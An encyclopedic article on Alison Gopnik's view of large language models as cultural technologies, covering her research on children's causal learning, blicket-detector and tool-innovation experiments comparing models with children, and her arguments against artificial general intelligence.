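# Alison Gopnik's view of large language models as cultural technologies

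## Children as scientists and the first statement of the view, to 2022

Alison Gopnik is a developmental psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, who has spent most of her career studying how young children learn about causes. Since 2022 she has also argued that large language models are cultural technologies, meaning tools that change how people get information from other people, as writing, print, libraries and internet search did. These models are the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and companies first train them to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of human writing. Gopnik does not consider them intelligent agents, whether clever or stupid. Her view grew out of her work on children, whom she regularly uses as an example of learners who find things out for themselves.

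### How children learn

In *Making AI More Human*, a *Scientific American* article, Gopnik (2017) illustrated the puzzle with her grandson Augie, then five. All that reached Augie from outside was light on his retinas and vibrating air in his ears, yet he had worked out that a newly discovered titanosaur ate plants and was therefore not very scary. Recovering the structure of the world from such data is an inverse problem. It is harder than working out what light a known object will reflect, because many different worlds would produce the same data, so the learner needs something besides the data to choose among them.

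Gopnik's answer, which she and the psychologist Henry Wellman set out in the 1990s, is called the "theory theory". It holds that children build intuitive theories of physics, biology and other people's minds, and revise them much as scientists do. *The Impact of a Construction Play on 5- to 6-Year-Old Children’s Reasoning*, a study of how children judge whether block structures will stand, describes what intuitive and scientific theories have in common. Both represent causes, can organize assumptions from general to particular, explain regularities and predict new ones, and change, often gradually, in response to counterevidence.

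From the early 2000s Gopnik and her colleagues put this into mathematical form with Bayesian inference, a rule for updating beliefs. If *h* is a hypothesis and *d* the data, then P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / P(d). A hypothesis is more probable given the data if it was plausible beforehand and if it makes the data likely. The 2017 article contrasts this "top-down" method, which starts from hypotheses, with the "bottom-up" method of neural networks, which extract patterns from many examples. Gopnik thinks children do both, learning from one or two cases and also coming up with concepts they did not have at the start, though she conceded that nobody had much idea how.

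Much of Gopnik's later work concerns how children gather evidence for their theories. Gopnik (2020), in *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions*, starts with the choice between a reliable old restaurant and an untried one. The old one provides a good meal but no new information, while the new one could be worse or better. Learners face the same trade-off with ideas. A learner who makes only small changes to a current belief soon has a workable one, but may never reach a much better explanation that is very different. Computer scientists often handle this by searching widely and rather randomly at first, then narrowing the search. Gopnik proposes that human life follows the same pattern, with a long, protected childhood for exploring and an adulthood for exploiting what the child found.

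One of her laboratory's experiments shows how narrowing the possibilities too soon can prevent learning. Participants chose whether to place blocks on a machine, and some blocks brought rewards while others brought losses. The rule depended on two features together: black striped blocks brought losses, while white striped and black spotted blocks brought rewards. After a single loss, adults tended to blame one feature, such as blackness, and avoid every block that had it, so they never saw the evidence that would have corrected them. Preschoolers kept trying all the blocks and learned the rule.

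Researchers still disagree about how generally children explore more than adults. *Novelty and uncertainty differentially drive exploration across development* cites several studies in which children and adolescents explored more than adults. But *Computational Approaches Reveal Developmental Shifts in Exploratory Play* reports work by Pelz and Kidd in which older children explored the physical world more broadly and younger ones tended to repeat themselves. Because that work compared children with one another, it doesn't challenge the difference between children and adults, but it is hard to reconcile with a steady decline in exploration from infancy onwards. Gopnik acknowledges that adults may explore more widely in some settings, and that children are worse than adults at making useful new tools.

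Gopnik cites Alan Turing as an early proponent of taking the child as a model for AI. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) is famous for a game in which a machine succeeds if a judge cannot tell its typed conversation from a person's. Turing also suggested in the paper that researchers simulate a child's mind instead of an adult's and then educate it. Gopnik takes his point to be that adults possess knowledge whereas children construct it. However, Turing assumed that a child's mind has less built-in structure than Gopnik does. He likened the child's brain to a notebook from the stationer's, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets".

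### The blicket detector

Gopnik and the psychologist David Sobel introduced the standard instrument for this research, the blicket detector, in 2000. It is a box that lights up when someone puts certain blocks, called "blickets", on it. The word is invented, so children start out knowing nothing about blickets. Kosoy, Liu and colleagues, with Gopnik as last author, moved the box onto a screen and used three objects at a time in *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models* (2022). The box follows either a disjunctive rule, under which any one blicket lights it, or a conjunctive rule, under which it needs at least two blickets together.

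In this example there are three objects, A, B and C, and at least one is a blicket. If the machine is disjunctive, any non-empty set of the three could be the blickets, which gives seven hypotheses. A conjunctive machine needs at least two blickets to light, so only AB, AC, BC and ABC are possible, which gives four more. The learner therefore begins with eleven hypotheses. If the machine is in fact conjunctive and the blickets are A and B, the four tests below identify the rule and the blickets. The letters in the middle columns name the blickets under each remaining hypothesis.

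| Test | Result | Disjunctive hypotheses left | Conjunctive hypotheses left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | A, B, C, AB, AC, BC, ABC | AB, AC, BC, ABC | 11 |
| A and B together | Lights | A, B, AB, AC, BC, ABC | AB, ABC | 8 |
| A alone | Dark | B, BC | AB, ABC | 4 |
| B alone | Dark | None | AB, ABC | 2 |
| A and C together | Dark | None | AB | 1 |

If the last test had lit the machine, the answer would have been ABC. A Bayesian learner who started by considering all eleven hypotheses equally likely would raise the probability of the true one from 1/11 to 1/8, then to 1/4, 1/2 and 1.

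Choosing the tests is harder than crossing out hypotheses, which is routine. Testing A alone was a good choice because either result would rule out four of the remaining eight hypotheses. A child who puts all three objects on the machine learns nothing, because it lights up under all eleven hypotheses. Kosoy and colleagues point out that a learner rewarded just for turning on the light would settle on putting all three objects on the machine. The best strategy they computed needs 3.55 tests on average.

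Prior beliefs about the *kind* of rule matter just as much. Psychologists call such a belief an overhypothesis, an idea that *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) traces to the philosopher Nelson Goodman in 1955. A learner who knows that the machine is conjunctive starts with four hypotheses and can finish in two tests, AB and then AC. A learner convinced that it is disjunctive runs out of hypotheses at the third test and must either give up that belief or decide that the machine is broken. In the experiments that Gopnik reviewed in 2020, both children and adults at first thought a combination rule unlikely. After seeing evidence for one, the children were substantially better than the adults at inferring it.

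### Learning from text

A large language model acquires its knowledge differently. Software cuts the training text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the token that actually follows a little more probable next time. *Why Do Neural Language Models Still Need Commonsense Knowledge* (2022) gives the objective for OpenAI's GPT series as maximizing P(A_N | A_1…A_N−1), the probability of the N-th token given all those before it. GPT-3, the model Gopnik mainly had in mind in 2022, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020).

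Nobody has to label this material by hand, since the text itself supplies the right answer each time. Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, therefore call the method self-supervised, while Gopnik, writing the same year, calls it "supervised". The error doesn't affect her argument, which depends on the fact that the network, during this training, neither chooses its next piece of evidence nor acts on the world to see what happens. Its evidence about causes comes from what people have written down. This limitation shouldn't be overstated, because a written record of the four tests above contains everything a child would learn by running them, but the child has the advantage of having thought of the tests.

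### The talk and essays of 2022

Gopnik was comparing AI with small children before GPT-3. "AIs Versus Four-Year-Olds" (Gopnik, 2019), her chapter in *Possible Minds*, a collection of essays on AI, described the field as largely a set of techniques for finding statistical patterns in large data sets. The chapter addressed what AI systems lacked, and in 2022 she added the view that large language models are cultural technologies.

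In July 2022, Gopnik gave a sixteen-minute talk, *Large Language Models as a Cultural Technology*, at the Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing in Berkeley. She observed that recent work had focused on whether the models resemble individual intelligent agents. She proposed that they are instead a means of cultural transmission, which passes on the accumulated information of other humans in compact form.

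On 11 June, the *Washington Post* reported that Google had suspended an engineer, Blake Lemoine, for arguing that its language model LaMDA might be sentient, according to The Economist's *Could artificial intelligence become sentient?* Lemoine said he would have taken it for a "seven-year-old, eight-year-old kid that happens to know physics". Gopnik's essay "What AI Still Doesn't Know How to Do" appeared in the *Wall Street Journal* the following month. In the passages that the technology writer Irving Wladawsky-Berger quotes, she calls the models "neither truly intelligent agents nor deceptively dumb" and says that whether they are really smart is the wrong question.

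She repeated the argument that October in *Children, Creativity, and the Real Key to Intelligence*, a column she wrote as president of the Association for Psychological Science for its magazine, the *Observer*. In both pieces, she based the argument on a comparison with a library. In her view, it makes no more sense to ask if GPT-3 is intelligent, or knows about the world, than to ask the same of her university's library or of a Google search.

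Gopnik's claim is that intelligence is the wrong scale for a language model, as it is for a library, not that the model scores low on it. Asking whether either is intelligent is what philosophers call a category mistake, like asking what colour the number seven is. Some readers missed this distinction even then. Mitchell and Krakauer grouped the library view with those who deny that the models understand language, although the first of their own open questions, whether talk of understanding is "simply a category error", describes it better. They also cite a 2022 survey in which 480 language researchers split 51 to 49 per cent on whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some non-trivial sense. Gopnik's position rejects that question, so it does not fit comfortably with either half.

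This kind of claim is hard to test, because a higher test score would not by itself turn a cultural technology into an agent, just as acquiring more books does not turn a library into a scholar. But Gopnik never relied on the category argument alone. The abstract of the July talk says that the models are very bad at simple reasoning tasks, and the *Observer* column says that they generalize poorly to examples unlike their training data. These predictions about performance can turn out false, or become false as the models change, and someone could accept either them or the comparison with a library without accepting the other.

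The column opens with an anecdote about a four-year-old and GPT-3. The child, puzzled by the clock high on Berkeley's campanile, a bell tower, decided that people had put it there so that children could not reach it and break it. GPT-3, given the same question, answered that the clock was there because it was a campanile clock, or to tell the time. The child's explanation is almost certainly wrong and GPT-3's second answer is sensible, but Gopnik admires the child for producing a new causal hypothesis, about what the builders wanted, that fits the facts he had. The anecdote is only one case, and it is evidence about originality far more than accuracy.

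### Why a library might matter more than a mind

Gopnik treats GPT-3 as important when she calls it a kind of library, since her examples are technologies that upended societies. In Plato's account, Socrates thought writing was a bad idea because readers could not question a text as they could a speaker, and might believe something just because it was written down. Gopnik writes in the column that he was right. UC Tech News' *Rethinking AI* reports that she returned to the passage in a 2023 talk, quoting his complaint that writings, when questioned, "go on telling just the same thing forever". That complaint fits books better than chatbots, which answer follow-up questions, but his worry about misplaced trust applies just as much to chatbots.

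Her other example is cheap print, which let Benjamin Franklin publish pamphlets that spread the word about democracy. She credits it with supporting the best aspects of the American Revolution, but says it also produced a flood of libel and obscenity that contributed to the worst aspects of the French Revolution. Any summary of what earlier people thought, whether an old wives' tale or a language model's output, inherits their biases and errors. Societies coped with writing and print by inventing editors, librarians, libel laws and privacy rules, and Gopnik expects language models to need similar inventions.

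Gopnik ranks such technologies so high because she agrees with psychologists such as Joseph Henrich that passing information from one generation to the next is central to our species' evolutionary success. One new intelligent agent, however able, would add one more learner to the billions already here, while a better means of transmission changes what all those learners start from. The gains also accumulate, because each generation passes on what it received along with what it added. This argument is much weaker against an artificial agent that a company could run in a million copies.

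Gopnik describes cultural progress as a balance between imitation, which reproduces or recombines what people already know, and innovation, which goes beyond it. The column describes GPT-3 as essentially imitating millions of human writers. She attributes innovation above all to children and adolescents, and the 2020 paper on childhood suggests why they should be good at it. Adults who have built their lives on a set of assumptions tend to patch them when the world changes. Gopnik still thought of computers as operated by keyboard, with exceptions, while her preschool grandchildren assumed that computers work by touch and voice. To see whether the models imitate or innovate, she and her colleagues had already given GPT-3 a written version of the block-machine problem. By her account, four-year-olds solved the problem and GPT-3 "bombed".

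## The 2023 paper and its two experiments

In her 2022 essays, Gopnik supported the library comparison with an anecdote and a brief mention of an experiment. She and two of her doctoral students, Eunice Yiu and Eliza Kosoy, developed it into an academic paper with data, *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* (Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik, 2023). The paper repeats that large language models are cultural technologies and explains why they should do well on some problems and badly on others. It then compares models with children on two kinds of problem: finding substitutes for missing tools and figuring out the workings of a blicket detector, a box that lights up for certain blocks.

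### The argument

The argument begins with a distinction between transmission and truth-seeking. Transmission means passing a representation faithfully from one person to another, whether or not it is true. Truth-seeking means building a model of the outside world and revising it when evidence contradicts it, as perception, causal inference and science do.

The best evidence that these are different processes is overimitation, which *Imitation and Innovation* (Legare and Nielsen, 2015) describes as copying actions that are causally irrelevant to the goal. A child who sees an adult tap a box before opening it may tap it too, though the tap does nothing. Copying everything is a reliable way to learn a complicated skill, but a child who has only copied doesn't know why the box opens, and will be stuck if the box changes. Yiu and colleagues add that children at first believe what people tell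 them, until other evidence directly contradicts it. The two processes overlap, however, because children also copy selectively. They leave out failed attempts and steps that plainly have no effect, so some of their imitation depends on causal understanding.

The paper links this distinction to the balance between imitation and innovation that Gopnik thinks cultural progress depends on. In *Tradition and Invention*, Jagiello, Heyes and Whitehouse also hold that cultural evolution needs both, but they count any new cultural variant as an innovation, whether it arises "by accident or design". Yiu and colleagues use the word only for new knowledge or skill that comes from contact with a changing world. A language model that recombined old ideas and occasionally produced a combination that people kept would be innovating by the broader definition but not the narrower one.

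Imitation, in the paper's sense, includes both copying and interpolation, which means generalizing within what is already known. Someone who knows that a two-foot ladder reaches one shelf can infer that a taller ladder will reach a higher one. A Wikipedia article is new text that none of its editors could have written alone, and the authors grant that language models produce this kind of novelty. Innovation requires extrapolation, which means inferring possibilities very different from anything observed or passed on. Interpolation and extrapolation differ in degree, and it is hard to say where the known ends for a model trained on much of the internet.

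A language model trained to predict the next word does well by matching what people wrote, whether or not they were right. Yiu and colleagues argue that nothing in this training is designed for perception, causal inference or theory formation. They therefore object to calling a model's false statements "hallucinations", because the word implies that the model can tell true representations from false ones, and they deny that it can. They add that a model's output probabilities do not distinguish uncertainty that more data would remove from uncertainty due to chance, as in a coin toss.

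This is the weakest step in the argument. Training can give a network abilities that it doesn't directly reward and that nobody designed it to produce. Most texts are about the world, so a network that kept track of how the world works would often predict them better. For example, working out which blocks are blickets helps to predict the last line of a written report of blicket tests. Experiments are needed to find out whether a particular model does this.

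Yiu and colleagues want experiments mainly to learn how abilities can be acquired. A correct exam answer alone doesn't show whether it came from memory or understanding. But if a model trained only on text has an ability, text must be enough to acquire it. Models write grammatical sentences, for instance, which suggests that patterns in language are enough for learning syntax. If models lack an ability, it may depend on contact with the world. The authors say they are not trying to decide whether language models are intelligent agents, or to devise a "gotcha" test that would. They think causal inference systems, and reinforcement learning systems that build a model of their surroundings by acting on them, may come closer to truth-seeking than language models do, though they consider these systems very limited compared with children.

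By this reasoning, a model that passed every test in the paper would not count as an innovator, because its success would show only that the tests required nothing beyond what can be learned from text. This is a coherent way to study abilities, but it is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that language models are "not innovators themselves". That conclusion relies on the models' failures, and if failing the tests is evidence that models cannot innovate, passing them ought to be evidence that they can.

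### The tool study

In the tool study's innovation task, each problem set a goal and took away the usual tool. For example, participants had to draw a circle without a compass, and could choose a ruler, a teapot or a stove. The ruler is tempting because people associate it with compasses, but it doesn't help here. The teapot looks nothing like a compass, but it has a round bottom to trace. The stove is irrelevant. In the imitation task, participants saw the same objects and chose the one that "would go best" with the compass, which is the ruler.

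The participants were 42 children aged three to seven, who watched animations of the problems, and 30 adults. Yiu and colleagues gave the same problems as text to five models available in 2023. Because the models sometimes changed their answers when the options came in a different order, the researchers asked each question six times, once for every possible order. They set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's word choices, to 0. An answer scored 1 if it named the right object and 0 otherwise.

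| Participants | Goes best with the usual tool (%) | Solves the problem (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 84.9 | 95.7 |
| Children | 88.4 | 85.2 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 83.3 | 75.9 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo (OpenAI) | 73.1 | 58.9 |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 69.9 | 58.2 |
| FLAN-T5 (Google) | 74.8 | 45.7 |
| text-davinci-003 (OpenAI) | 59.9 | 8.9 |

Guessing would score about 33 per cent, as would always picking the first option, since each object comes first in two of the six orders. Text-davinci-003 scored far lower, at 8.9 per cent, probably because it favoured the ruler. Yiu and colleagues report that the models tended to choose the ruler again when the task was to draw a circle. A strong tendency to pick whatever usually appears alongside a compass raises the imitation score but pushes the innovation score below chance. Replies that named none of the three objects also scored zero, so the ruler may not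 explain the whole shortfall.

The newer models did much better. OpenAI's three models, in order of release, scored 8.9, 58.9 and 75.9 per cent on the innovation task. GPT-4, the newest of them, was only about nine points behind the children. The standard errors, which measure how far a score might be off by chance, are 4.3 points for GPT-4 and 3.2 for the children. By a rough calculation, the gap between them is about 1.7 times its own standard error, and researchers usually want about two before they rule out chance. The gap of nearly 20 points between GPT-4 and the adults is much too large to attribute to chance. The paper says only that GPT-4 was less innovative than *adults*, although its title refers to something that children can do and models cannot "(yet)".

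The models also had some trouble with the imitation task. Claude scored 18.5 points below the children on that task and 27 points below them on the innovation task, so part of its difficulty may have been with the questions in general. FLAN-T5 and text-davinci-003 fit the paper's prediction much better, since their scores fell by 29 and 51 points from the imitation task to the innovation task.

These were interim results from a study still under way. In the conference abstract *Discovering New Functions in Everyday Tools by Children, Adults and LLM's*, Yiu and Gopnik (2023) reported results from 42 children and 40 adults, and said that language models did not come near human performance. In *Imitation versus Innovation*, the May preprint of the paper, Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) called the models "much less capable" than children and adults at choosing a new tool. The October version, which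 added GPT-4, drops the word "much". Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik could not tell whether GPT-4 did better because OpenAI had trained it on images as well as text, or because of further training on human feedback, which may only remove the most obvious mistakes.

In the Association for Psychological Science's *Artificial Intelligence Systems Excel at Imitation, but Not Innovation*, Yiu said that children can imagine completely new uses for objects, such as drawing a circle with a teapot. In the study, however, the children only had to recognize the teapot as useful when someone offered it. The researchers chose this easier task because young children find it hard to build new tools from scratch.

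Qian, Ha and colleagues (2026) set a harder problem in *CreativityBench*. In each of its 14,000 tasks, a model must choose an object from a household scene, name the part that would do the job and explain how to use it. GPT-5.2 chose the right object 52 per cent of the time, and both the right object and the right part only 18 per cent. However, the researchers had used GPT-5.2 to generate the tasks and their official answers, and the open-source model Qwen3-32B still beat it on both measures, with 62 and 26 per cent. A low score might therefore reflect disagreement about the best solution as much as a lack of inventiveness. The main results also compare models only with one another, so they don't show whether children would do better.

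### Children at the blicket machine

The paper's second line of evidence draws on an experiment in which Kosoy and colleagues watched 85 children aged four to six explore an on-screen blicket detector at a science museum. The two-by-two design varied the machine's rule and the evidence the children saw beforehand. The machine needed either one blicket to activate it (disjunctive) or two (conjunctive). Before using it, the children watched a video of two other machines, one striped and one dotted. For 45 children, the video showed that one machine was conjunctive and the other disjunctive. The other 40 saw evidence that fitted many rules.

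On average the children lit the new machine in under 25 seconds, but they tested it for about three minutes in total. Of those who had seen both rules at work, 71 per cent gathered enough evidence to identify the blickets, compared with 32 per cent of the others. The best strategy takes only three or four tests, but about two-thirds of the children tried the same objects in different orders, and about one in six tested the machine with nothing on it. Kosoy and colleagues think the children were considering more possibilities than the experimenters had, including that order mattered or that the machine worked only some of the time. That would be a sensible way to approach an unfamiliar machine.

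The children were more likely to call an object a blicket if it was one, but their sorting was far from perfect. The researchers didn't ask them whether the machine was conjunctive or disjunctive, because children this young rarely give a meaningful answer to such a question. Yiu and colleagues claim more than this study measured when they write that children "learned novel causal overhypotheses", meaning abstract rules such as "this machine needs two blickets". Earlier experiments, in which adults supplied the evidence, support the claim better.

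### Machines on the same problem

In *Towards Understanding How Machines Can Learn Causal Overhypotheses*, Kosoy, Chan and colleagues (2022) adapted the task for several kinds of AI, including A2C and PPO2, two reinforcement learning algorithms, which learn by trial and error from rewards. The researchers represented the objects as symbols, so the algorithms did not have to recognize them visually, and allowed several objects on the machine at once. After exploring, each program was tested on which objects were blickets. It gained a point for each right answer and lost one for each wrong answer, and a perfect score was 3.

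The two algorithms had up to 120,000 rounds of practice, but they learned the task only if the practice covered every possible case. Neither did well on cases the researchers held back. Both could still quickly tell conjunctive machines from disjunctive ones, but they couldn't work out which objects were blickets. Kosoy and colleagues suspect that the programs had memorized patterns, though they admit that the task may have too few possible cases to generalize from.

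Behaviour cloning, which trains a network to copy another program's recorded actions, scored between −0.16 and 0.22. A decision transformer, a more elaborate imitator that also takes a target reward as input, scored only 0.16 after learning from random play, but 2.37 when that play included 15 forced steps of exploration before the quiz. This improvement supports Gopnik's emphasis on gathering evidence, but it also shows how much imitation can achieve when the evidence is good.

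The language models did not explore. GPT-3 and Google's PaLM read descriptions of the striped and dotted machines, then of enough tests of a new machine to determine its rule and which objects were blickets. Yiu and colleagues describe the models' evidence as the data that the children had produced, but the researchers wrote a complete set of tests themselves for GPT-3 and PaLM. These two models therefore had better evidence than many of the children had gathered.

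The results for these two models consist of twelve answers. GPT-3 gave one in each of the four conditions. PaLM gave two in each, one with a plain prompt and one with a prompt that included two worked examples. PaLM identified exactly the right blickets in four of its answers, and GPT-3 in none. The models did better on the rule. Where the earlier machines had revealed both rules, the models chose the right one in five cases out of six, although PaLM's worked examples had stated the rules. Yet Yiu and colleagues write that language models "did not produce the correct causal overhypotheses". Their conclusion also covers ChatGPT and Google's LaMDA, but it doesn't fit these answers from GPT-3 and PaLM, in which the mistakes were mostly about the blickets.

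The scores make GPT-3's mistakes look slightly worse than they were. The prompt asked which objects were blickets without limiting the question to the new machine, and GPT-3 listed up to nine, including some from the earlier machines. In one answer, the researchers counted six objects as wrong, but three of them had been blickets on the earlier machines. The other three had not, so the ambiguous question does not fully explain GPT-3's failure.

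Kosoy, Reagan and colleagues (2023) tested LaMDA, the model whose supposed sentience had made the news in 2022, more thoroughly in *Comparing Machines and Children*. They turned twelve classic child psychology experiments into text, ran each ten times and rated the answers from 0 to 5. LaMDA averaged 4.33 on social and moral understanding, such as preferring someone who helps to someone who hinders, but only 1.34 on causal reasoning. On the blicket tasks its scores ranged from 0.44 to 1.12. In a task about gears it scored 3.42 when one gear pushed another, and 2.02 when two gears had to push each other. The children in the original gear study had accepted the unusual arrangement as readily as the common one. The paper's argument predicts this pattern, since advice about helpful people is more common in text than descriptions of new machines.

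In pilot tests, LaMDA had cited published papers about blickets, so the invented word was evidently in its training text. Kosoy and colleagues replaced "blicket" with "zerpda", and LaMDA confidently identified the zerpda as a bright blue wig. Familiarity with the published experiments can't explain these failures, because it would normally make a test too easy. But it makes any later success on the standard blicket problem harder to interpret.

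Kosoy and colleagues suggest that this kind of learning may require exploring the real world. However, GPT-3 and PaLM made mistakes even though the prompt contained all the evidence they needed, so what they lacked was the ability to reason from it. Children may develop that ability by exploring, but a model might acquire it in another way, such as further training on problems with checkable answers. The experimenters also did not let the language models choose their own tests, although Gopnik's account of childhood emphasizes this part of the problem most.

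## The case against artificial general intelligence, 2024 to early 2026

From 2024, Gopnik increasingly directed her argument at artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI system that would match people across the whole range of mental tasks. She has two objections to the idea that AGI is close. She argues that large language models are the wrong kind of thing to turn into intelligent agents, and she denies that general intelligence exists at all, in people or in machines. The two claims are independent, and the evidence for the second is weaker.

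### The golem and the stone soup

Gopnik thinks that people misjudge AI partly because they tell the wrong story about it. In *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology* (2025), an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen on Conversations with Tyler, she called the usual picture of AI the "golem view". In the legend of the golem, someone shapes a creature from clay and brings it to life by mystical means, and in many versions nobody can control it afterwards. Gopnik prefers the folk tale of stone soup, which she told the physicist Sean Carroll in *Alison Gopnik on Children, AI, and Modes of Thinking*, an episode of the Mindscape podcast.

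Visitors come to a village where nobody will share food. They announce that they can make soup from magic stones, and they set a pot boiling. They remark that the soup would be even better with an onion and a carrot, and a villager goes to find some. They say they added a chicken when they made it for the king, so somebody brings a chicken. The villagers marvel at getting so much soup from a stone.

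In Gopnik's version, the visitors are technology executives who promise to make AGI from a few algorithms, including gradient descent, which adjusts a network's parameters in training, and transformers, the network design behind most language models. The executives ask for data, and computer users hand over their books, their newspapers, and the text and pictures they have put on the internet. The system still gives stupid answers, so the executives ask people to rate its answers and train it further towards the ones people prefer. Gopnik mentions whole villages in Kenya doing the rating. The executives then ask users to find the prompts that get the best results, and finally declare that they have made AGI from a couple of algorithms.

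The stone soup tale is persuasive about who deserves credit, but the algorithms contribute more to a language model than the stones do to the soup. The soup would taste the same without the stones, whereas a search engine with the same web text can't write a cover letter. The origin of the training text also doesn't settle what the finished system can do, since most of what a scientist knows came from other people too.

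In *Involuntary Stone Soup AI*, the blogger Les Orchard objected to a different part of the story. In his version, the travellers brought the cauldron, the stones and the firewood, but took the onions, carrots and chickens without asking. Then they sold the soup back to the villagers and complained that there would be none to sell if they had to ask first. His objection applies more to the web text than to the other ingredients, since raters and users know that they are contributing. It does not challenge Gopnik's account of how the models work, and it strengthens her case for paying the people whose work went into them.

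### Markets, bureaucracies and scaling

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science* in March 2025, is the fullest academic statement of the view. Gopnik's co-authors were the political scientist Henry Farrell, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans. Shalizi had for some time been calling the view "Gopnikism". He thinks he coined the word in late 2022 or early 2023, but writes in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025) that he may have got it from Farrell, who is fairly sure it came from Shalizi.

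The article's main addition is a comparison with markets and bureaucracies. A price condenses an enormous amount of detail about who makes a product, at what cost, and who wants it, and buyers can act on the price without knowing any of that detail. Government statistics similarly condense information about a population. Such summaries are lossy, meaning they leave out detail that nobody can recover from them. The omissions can be harmful. Farrell and colleagues argue that central banks reduced the financial economy to a few variables, paid little attention to the housing market, and so let the instabilities build up that led to the crisis of 2008. They expect large models to be least accurate about situations that are new or rare in the training data.

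A market is a better comparison than a library for a system that writes new text on request, because no buyer or seller writes down a market price beforehand. But this comparison also makes it harder to deny that the models produce something new. The article suggests that large models could find patterns in human knowledge "invisible to any particular human". Finding such a pattern might still count as imitation under the narrow definition of innovation in Gopnik's 2023 paper, since the model would only be reorganizing what people had written, although a scientist who found the same pattern would normally get credit for a discovery.

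The authors reject the idea that scaling (giving current designs more data and computing power) will turn large models into agents. Their reason, also given in the 2023 paper, is that a system built to generate likely text has no conception of truth. In his own commentary, Shalizi writes more bluntly that telling a model to be an agent only makes it produce the sort of text that would follow a description of an agent. He compares the fear that language models will grow into uncontrollable AGI to nightmares about library card catalogues going feral.

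Even if that is right about scaling, companies can also train a model on something besides predicting text, or connect it to tools and let it see the results of using them. Gopnik leaves open the possibility that machines could be truth-seekers. In the article, she and her coauthors see no reason in principle why an artificial system could not one day perceive a changing world, build models of it and revise them, since human brains do this. They say that the systems attempting it, in robotics for example, are still far from human abilities.

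### Does general intelligence exist?

When Gopnik speaks to AI researchers, she shows a slide that reads "there's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural". She told Mindscape that it always gets a sharp intake of breath. She argues that cognitive science finds different abilities in tension with one another, rather than a single substance that makes a person or machine better at everything the more they have of it. Her main example is the trade-off between exploring and exploiting, which she also uses to explain childhood. The habits that help with one get in the way of the other.

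No single starting belief is best for every blicket machine. Suppose that almost all the machines need one blicket to turn on, and a learner sees evidence that is ten times as likely if this machine needs two as if it needs one. An adult who started out 95 per cent sure of the one-blicket rule should now give the two-blicket rule a probability of about 34 per cent, and will stay with the usual answer. A child who started out undecided should give it 91 per cent. The child is right if the machine is unusual, and the adult is right if the evidence was a fluke. Gopnik said on Conversations with Tyler that a learner with the child's flatter expectations would probably do worse on an IQ test.

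One system might still be good at both exploring and exploiting even if, as Gopnik says, nobody can do both at the same time. Several of her own examples show ways around this limit. A program can search widely first and settle down later, as she thinks people do. Some ants and bees scout while others work, and academics take sabbaticals. A computer system could use all of these arrangements. Gopnik points out that the young brain is flexible but not very effective, and that it becomes more effective with age by strengthening some connections and pruning the rest. An adult can't reverse this process, but engineers can save a copy of a network from early in its training and return to it whenever they like, or run a thousand copies with different settings and compare the results.

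Exploring still uses computing power that is then unavailable for anything else. But a trade-off limits how good a system can be at two things *with given resources*. Car designers trade speed against fuel economy, and a modern car can still beat an old one on both. AGI in the usual sense requires a machine to match people at a wide range of tasks, and people are subject to the same trade-off. Gopnik's argument would rule out a mind that was the best possible at everything, but not one that is better than people at everything they do.

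Human abilities also don't always trade off against each other. People who do well on one part of an IQ test tend to do well on the others, which would not happen if every ability came at the expense of another. Psychologists summarize this pattern in a statistic called *g*. The psychologist Steven Pinker, who also considers the concept of general intelligence meaningless, accepts *g* as a real variable but compares it to horsepower, which is a meaningful measure of a car but not the mechanism that makes it go. Gopnik answers that IQ tests mostly measure how well people do at school, which is on the exploiting side of the trade-off. When Cowen objected that openness to experience, a personality trait, correlates with higher IQ, she replied that personality research also treats loose labels as if they were real things. Her reply gives a reason to distrust the correlation but no evidence of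 a trade-off.

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) agree with Gopnik that no single scale of intelligence exists, since any way of weighting chess against vision or grasping would be arbitrary. But they keep the concept of general intelligence, which they define as the ability to achieve a broad range of goals in a broad range of environments. It comes in degrees along many dimensions, and neither people nor machines have all of it. On this account, AI may be superhuman at some tasks and make mistakes at others that few people would make. A surprising failure, for instance on a blicket problem, would not by itself show that a system lacked general intelligence, nor would an excellent IQ score show that it had it.

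Defenders of AGI have replied to claims like Gopnik's, though not to her by name. In December 2025 Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who was then leaving Meta, said that general intelligence doesn't exist because human intelligence is highly specialized. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered that LeCun was confusing general with *universal* intelligence, as The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports. Hassabis granted that any finite system must specialize to some degree. He argued that a system is general if its architecture could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data, and he thinks that both brains and current AI models come close to this. His distinction is a good answer to the argument that specialization disproves generality. It is a less effective answer to the conflict between exploring and exploiting, which arises because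 time and memory are limited.

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) went further in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, arguing in *Nature* that AGI has arrived. Erika Johnson of UC San Diego summarizes their case as a series of tiers. The lowest requires adequate conversation, the next requires gold-medal performance in olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and the best language models already meet both. Chen and colleagues call the view that general intelligence doesn't exist even in humans "coherent and philosophically interesting", but set it aside as too disconnected from most discussion of AI. This leaves the argument unanswered, but it is reasonable, because most predictions about AGI concern whether one system will be able to do most of the mental work that people do. Those predictions could come true even if Gopnik is entirely right that no single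 capacity lies behind such a range of abilities.

### Empowerment and causal learning

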